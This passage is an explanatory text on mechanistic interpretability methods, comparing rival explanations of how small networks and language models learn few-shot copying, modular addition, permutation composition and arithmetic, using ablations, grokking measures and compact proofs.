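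The copying component changes how the whole network learns, so the result doesn't show that induction heads don't matter for few-shot learning, or that having fewer of them helps. In an ordinary model, the training signal loses more than 99% of its size when it passes back through an output layer that is much narrower than the vocabulary. The copying component provides a second path that loses much less, especially early in a text.

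Godey and Artzi tested this explanation in two ways. When they stopped the training signal from passing through the copying component to the rest of the network, most of the benefit disappeared. They also trained models to read single bytes, a vocabulary small enough to avoid the bottleneck, and found that the copying component did not improve them. The better scores therefore come mainly from better training, not from the smaller number of induction heads.

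The study shows that a model can be good at few-shot tasks with few induction heads in its main network, but not that few-shot learning can do without copying, which has only moved to another component. HAPAX is a better test of that question because its models copied less. Counting the induction heads in the byte-level models would also be informative. If they have fewer induction heads than ordinary byte-level models but perform equally well, better training can't be masking the harm from losing those heads.

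### What the result implies about the ordinary model

If a capability develops without the mechanism, the mechanism isn't necessary for learning that capability. The ordinary model may still use the mechanism, though, so interpreting the result also requires an ablation of the ordinary model.

| Ablating the mechanism in the ordinary model | Training without the mechanism | Most likely interpretation |
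|---|---|---|
| The capability drops | The capability develops | The ordinary model uses the mechanism, but another route exists |
| The capability drops | The capability doesn't develop | The capability may need the mechanism both to develop and to work |
| No drop | The capability develops | The mechanism is not important for this capability |
| No drop | The capability doesn't develop | The mechanism may be a temporary stepping stone |

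The "no drop" rows apply only if the researcher has ruled out compensation by other components. The rows in which the capability doesn't develop apply only if the training change did no other harm.

HAPAX models may use a different mechanism from the ordinary model. Şahin and colleagues ablated previous-token heads, which supply the information that induction heads need. Ablating the top two reduced the ordinary model's accuracy to nearly zero, but the same kind of ablation did less damage to the HAPAX models. The ordinary model may therefore depend on parts of the induction circuit that the HAPAX models can partly do without. Previous-token heads also have other uses, such as joining the pieces of a word, so the result doesn't show that the ordinary model needs induction itself.

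If the capability doesn't develop, the most likely alternative explanation is lost training signal. The random-masking control for HAPAX rules this out for copying, but it stopped at step 5,000, before most few-shot ability had developed. The early stop hardly affects the main conclusion, because the HAPAX model did about as well as the ordinary one despite having less signal. It matters more for the sentence-level tasks and the stricter version, where performance fell. Training the control to the end would show how much of those drops came from having fewer tokens to learn from.

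A researcher can also vary the strength of the intervention, for example by masking a quarter, half or all of the tokens that induction can predict, plus enough random tokens to keep the number masked constant. A capability that depends on the mechanism should decline across these models as copying does. If it stays level while copying falls, it probably doesn't need much of the mechanism to develop.

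## Choosing between rival explanations of the same network

So far, most tests have compared one explanation with a baseline such as generic damage. Sometimes two explanations of the same network both beat the baseline, as when two algorithms fitted the tiny XOR network that Méloux and colleagues studied. Researchers then need a test for which the explanations predict different results.

The clearest examples are small networks that learn arithmetic, because researchers can try every possible input and the mathematics behind the tasks is well understood.

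### Modular addition as rotation

Modular addition wraps around like hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 is 1 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. It learned to add the other pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this late, sudden improvement "grokking".

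Nanda and colleagues concluded that the finished network adds by rotating:

1. It places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113. The whole number k is the frequency, which says how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle.
2. It combines the points for a and b to get the point for a + b.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when c is correct.
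4. It adds up these scores over several frequencies.

This is called the Fourier account, after the mathematical method of splitting a signal into waves. The network used only 5 of 56 possible frequencies, and a weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in its logits. Ablating any one of the five raised the loss considerably, while ablating all the other frequencies cut it by 70%.

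To see what to expect from such an ablation, suppose in a smaller case that a network adds modulo 5 using frequencies k = 1 and k = 2, and that each frequency contributes 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/5) to the logit of answer c.

| Distance of c from the right answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −1.62 | −1 |
| 2 | −1.62 | 0.62 | −1 |

With both frequencies, the right answer leads every wrong one by 5, but with either one alone it leads the runner-up by only about 1.38. The network still answers every question correctly, but the probability of the right answer falls from 97% to 64%. A researcher who measured only accuracy would wrongly conclude that the ablated frequency did nothing.

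### Following the mechanism through training

Nanda and colleagues used the Fourier account to define two measures for earlier checkpoints:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the logits. It shows how well the rotation mechanism works by itself.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs when only those five frequencies are removed. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five should do them little harm. Excluded loss should rise as the network comes to rely on rotation.

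| Phase | Passes through the data | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

These results count against an earlier suggestion that training searches at random until it finds a general solution. The rotation mechanism grew gradually, long before performance on unseen pairs improved. The sudden improvement came when weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights, removed the memorised answers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also describes grokking as a three-stage process in which weight decay prunes the unneeded frequencies.

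Both measures have to be calculated after training, because the key frequencies come from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict when grokking will happen. But their account does predict that in a new training run, excluded loss will rise before the loss on unseen pairs falls. Chughtai and colleagues found the same three phases, though partly overlapping, in a network that learned to combine permutations.

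The best measure of grokking may depend on the task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that measuring how few frequencies dominate is a good way to track grokking for modular addition, but that a different Fourier measure works better for multiplication. The Fourier account has also held up in transformers whose weights take only two or three values. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that these models tend to learn similar Fourier algorithms, though with more noise.

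### Two accounts of networks that combine permutations

A permutation is a way of rearranging objects. The 120 permutations of five objects form a group, in which doing one permutation after another gives a member of the group and each permutation can be undone. Networks trained on this group take two permutations, a and b, and must output their combination, ab.

As mentioned earlier, Chughtai and colleagues concluded that these networks turn each permutation into a matrix and multiply the matrices. A family of matrices that works for this is called a representation, and their main network used two:

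- The sign representation is a single number, 1 if the permutation takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number.
- The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices.

To score each possible answer c, the network multiplies the product of the matrices for a and b by the inverse of the matrix for c. The score is the trace of the result (the sum of its diagonal entries), which is largest when c is correct. Modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are 2 × 2 rotations, and a rotation by an angle θ has trace 2cos θ.

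The two traces together explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and the ablations also matched the account's predictions. The sign representation only separates even permutations from odd ones, while the standard representation is enough to identify the answer. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the product of the sign matrices, the loss rose from 0.000002 to 0.0009. Removing the product of the standard matrices raised it to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 expected from guessing.

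In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) recreated the set-up and came to a different conclusion. Their account uses subgroups, which are smaller groups inside the full one, such as all the permutations that leave object 5 in place. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed permutation gives a coset, such as all the permutations that move object 1 to position 5.

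A neuron could detect that coset by checking whether two positions match. Suppose the first permutation moves object 1 to position p, and the second moves whatever is in position q to position 5. The combined permutation moves object 1 to position 5 only if p = q. The first permutation adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the neuron's input, depending on p, and the second adds the negative of the number for q. The two sum to zero exactly when p = q. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of object and position, are enough to identify any permutation.

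Both accounts predict nearly the same logits, so the 84.8% figure cannot separate them. The trace of a permutation's standard matrix equals the number of objects the permutation leaves in place, minus one. Scoring c by this trace therefore amounts to counting the objects that ab and c send to the same positions, and the coset checks add up to the same count. The ablations cannot separate the accounts either, because removing the standard representation would also remove the information the coset checks need.

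Stander and colleagues looked for evidence that could distinguish the rival explanations. In 128 networks, the inputs to nearly every neuron were almost constant within each coset of some subgroup, which the representation account doesn't predict. Neurons for the same coset also affected the output in similar ways, with an average correlation of 81%. The correlation was about zero for neurons that shared only a family of related subgroups, even though these neurons often belong to the same representation.

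They also replaced the ReLU function, which turns negative inputs into zero, with the absolute value. A coset neuron only has to detect whether its two halves cancel, but ReLU also outputs zero in half of the cases in which they don't. As the coset account predicts, the change reduced the loss, from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

This seems to favour the coset account, but Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated the interventions on a network for which they knew that account was false, and the results went in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them is only weak evidence for it.

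Wu and colleagues propose an account that combines the two. The standard matrices act on a four-dimensional space containing five evenly spaced vectors, and each matrix shuffles these vectors just as its permutation shuffles the five objects. Each neuron corresponds to one pair of vectors, so a full circuit needs neurons for all 25 pairs. The matrices are therefore present, as Chughtai and colleagues thought. A neuron's input depends only on which vector a given vector is moved to, so it is the same for every permutation in a coset, as Stander and colleagues observed.

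The combined account also explains why retrained networks learn some representations more often than others. Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learn the standard representation more often than another one with matrices of the same size. The other representation shuffles at least ten vectors, so it needs 100 neurons instead of 25. In general, networks more often learned representations that need fewer vectors. The account fits these counts well, but Wu and colleagues already had them when they proposed it, so the fit is not a successful prediction.

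### Compact proofs across retrained networks

Wu and colleagues tested the accounts by turning each one into a proof about a network's accuracy. The proof works as follows:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate a minimum for how far the right answer leads in the idealised network.
3. Calculate a maximum for how much the real network's logits could change that lead.
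4. Count the inputs for which the minimum lead is larger than the maximum change.

If the right answer leads by at least 10 and the real network can reduce that lead by at most 3, the network must be correct. If it could reduce the lead by 12, the proof doesn't guarantee a correct answer for that input, though the network may well give one.

A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee of the network's accuracy, because the proof measures how far the real network departs from the idealised one. The proof also has to be compact, meaning faster than trying every input, because a researcher could try every input and guarantee the accuracy without understanding the network.

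Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks from different random starting weights. Trying every input took 2.20 seconds per network and showed an average accuracy of 100%. The proof based on the combined account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. The proof based on cosets guaranteed no accuracy above 0% for any of the 100. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from the representation account either, because it leaves out how the neurons multiply the matrices.

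Inspection showed that 45 of the other 55 networks don't fit the combined account. Some lack neurons for certain pairs of vectors. In others, a quantity that should be the same for every pair varies. These networks also have higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that their training settled on a poorer solution. The guarantee for the 45 networks was about 0%, although they do the task almost perfectly.

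That leaves about ten networks that seem to fit the account but have a guarantee below 95%. The average guarantee for all 55 networks that fit was 91.7%, so the average for these ten must be between about 54% and 77%. The explanation may be right for these networks, and the proof may give a lower guarantee than it could.

In all 100 networks, neurons concentrate on single representations and on cosets, which are the basic observations behind both earlier accounts. A researcher who checked only those two properties would have claimed to understand all 100 networks. The failed proofs led Wu and colleagues to look more closely and find the 45 exceptions.

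A guarantee of 0% is much weaker evidence against an explanation than a high guarantee is for it. Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst case wherever the coset explanation left something unspecified, and they acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

### The clock and the pizza

Researchers also disagree about how networks do modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that networks can add numbers on a circle in two ways. The clock algorithm adds the numbers' angles, as Nanda and colleagues described. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which line, or pizza slice, the midpoint is on.

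The pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums differ. This shows in the formulas for the logits:

clock = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

pizza = |cos(πk(a − b)/n)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

Both algorithms give perfect accuracy and use a few key frequencies, so they would pass many of the same tests. But ablating a frequency should affect them differently. The table uses addition modulo 5 again and shows how far the right answer leads, with each term doubled as before.

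| Difference between a and b | Clock, both frequencies | Clock, either one alone | Pizza, both frequencies | Pizza, only frequency 1 | Pizza, only frequency 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.38 | 5 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| 1 or 4 | 5 | 1.38 | 2.24 | 1.12 | 0.43 |
| 2 or 3 | 5 | 1.38 | 2.24 | 0.43 | 1.12 |

Ablating a frequency weakens every sum equally if the network uses the clock algorithm. If it uses the pizza algorithm, some sums are more likely to fail than others, depending on the difference between the two numbers being added.

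Zhong and colleagues ran this kind of test on two networks that add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed to be equal everywhere. With only one circle left in its input, the fixed-attention network scored 32.8%, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between a and b. The ordinary network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. When they isolated a circle in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits, while the clock formula explained 75%. If they had tested only the clock formula, that 75% might have been taken as support for it.

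They also trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention and found a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock as attention increased. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the accurate one-layer transformers and about 6% to 12% of deeper ones passed their strict test for circular inputs.

In 2025, two papers argued that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) compares this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows down the possible numbers, and only 10 fits both.

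In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle. The paper calls this set an approximate coset. In the example modulo 5, frequency 1 gives fairly high scores to answers that are off by one, and frequency 2 gives them to answers that are off by two, so no wrong answer scores well on both.

A description this broad could fit almost any network, so its value depends on what it rules out. McCracken and colleagues prove that a network can separate right answers from wrong ones using a number of frequencies that grows only logarithmically with n. For example, if the frequencies are random, nine are enough for the right answer to lead by a quarter of the largest possible logit with 90% probability when n = 113, and 12 are enough when n = 1,130. Networks of both kinds and networks without attention followed this pattern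 closely. The exception is networks with one hidden layer and no learned input vectors, which use nearly every frequency for reasons McCracken and colleagues don't know.

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (December 2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues compared hundreds of networks by the shape that the inputs to their neurons form. Networks with ordinary attention and networks with fixed attention both formed a disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle, as in the pizza algorithm. The researchers found this disc even in the published example of a clock network. Networks that initially kept the two input numbers separate formed a torus, or doughnut shape. The researchers concluded that the clock algorithm doesn't arise naturally in practice.

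This is good evidence that the two kinds of network start the calculation in nearly the same way. Their outputs still differ, because Zhong and colleagues found that accuracy depended on the difference between a and b in one network but not in the other. Whether the networks use the same algorithm therefore depends on what we want to predict. The shared description is enough to predict how many frequencies a new network will learn, but predicting which sums fail after an ablation still requires the separate formulas.

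### How language models add

Language models learn to add from ordinary text, and there are rival accounts of how they do it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They argue that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules carried out by individual MLP neurons. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron in Llama3-8B is active because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of all numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as two odd operands, and together the neurons give the most support to the correct answer, 158.

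In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough to produce correct answers. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to a recognisable rule. They counted a neuron as matched if the inputs that activate it most strongly overlapped enough with the inputs the rule covers, so a matched neuron may also do other things.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. It found that the models represent a number as a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add 37 and 45, a model would rotate each circle. On the circle of period 10, 7 and 5 give 2, the last digit of 82, while the line and the circle of period 100 give the sum's approximate size. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9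 to 14 move the two helices to the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs read the answer from it.

In one test, GPT-J was given a sum with the wrong first number, and the activation for that number was replaced. Inserting the real activation for the right number raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34. Inserting a helix fitted to that activation raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. The helix did worse than the general-purpose summary on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so these tasks may need information that the helix doesn't capture.

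Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock algorithm, but their evidence doesn't exclude the pizza algorithm. Both algorithms produce a circle for a + b, but in the pizza algorithm that circle shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of their own circles. Researchers could look for this shrinking in GPT-J by keeping one circle at a time and checking whether the results depend on the difference between a and b.

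The helix and heuristics accounts could both be right. For example, a neuron that is active for results ending in 2 could take its input from the helix's period-10 circle. But on their own, the two accounts imply different things about weaker models.

| Weakened model | If separate rules do the work | If rotating the helix does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Ablated copy | Without the neurons for results from 150 to 180, mainly those sums fail | Without the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10, answers to all sums are about the right size but often have the wrong last digit |
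| Earlier checkpoint | The model masters different groups of sums at different times, as it acquires the rules | Accuracy rises on most sums together, once the model can rotate the helix |
| Smaller relative | It fails on the groups of sums for which it lacks rules | It makes the same kind of digit error on all sums |

Researchers have tested only parts of this table. Nikankin and colleagues ablated the neurons for one rule at a time and compared accuracy on sums the rule covers with accuracy on other sums, the right comparison for the first row. They conclude that the rules together explain most of the models' accuracy. Kantamneni and Tegmark removed the whole helix, which did about as much damage as removing the entire activation. This shows that the helix matters for addition, but not whether losing a single circle causes the expected digit errors.

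Nikankin and colleagues also tracked the rules through training. The rules gradually came to resemble those in the final model, and they explained most of the model's behaviour even at early checkpoints. This counts against the idea that the model first used a different method and later replaced it. The helix remains a possible explanation because it may have developed over the same period. Tracking the rules and the helix at the same checkpoints would show which comes first.

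No one has properly tested either account on a smaller related model, but the existing models offer a substitute. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0% of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and GPT-J 80.5%, which means GPT-J missed about 1,950 of 10,000 sums. Both studies ran their main causal experiments only on questions the models answered correctly, so those experiments don't test whether either account can predict which sums a weaker model will miss. A researcher could fit any free settings in each account on half of the sums GPT-J misses, then use the account to predict GPT-J's errors on the other half.

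To test whether the two accounts describe a single mechanism, a researcher could replace the activations that reach the heuristic neurons with their helix components alone. If the neurons still respond to the same ranges and digits, the heuristics are a way of reading information from the helix. If many stop responding, they depend on information that the helix leaves out. Kantamneni and Tegmark have modelled the inputs to some of GPT-J's neurons with helices, so the next step would be to do the same for the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues identified.
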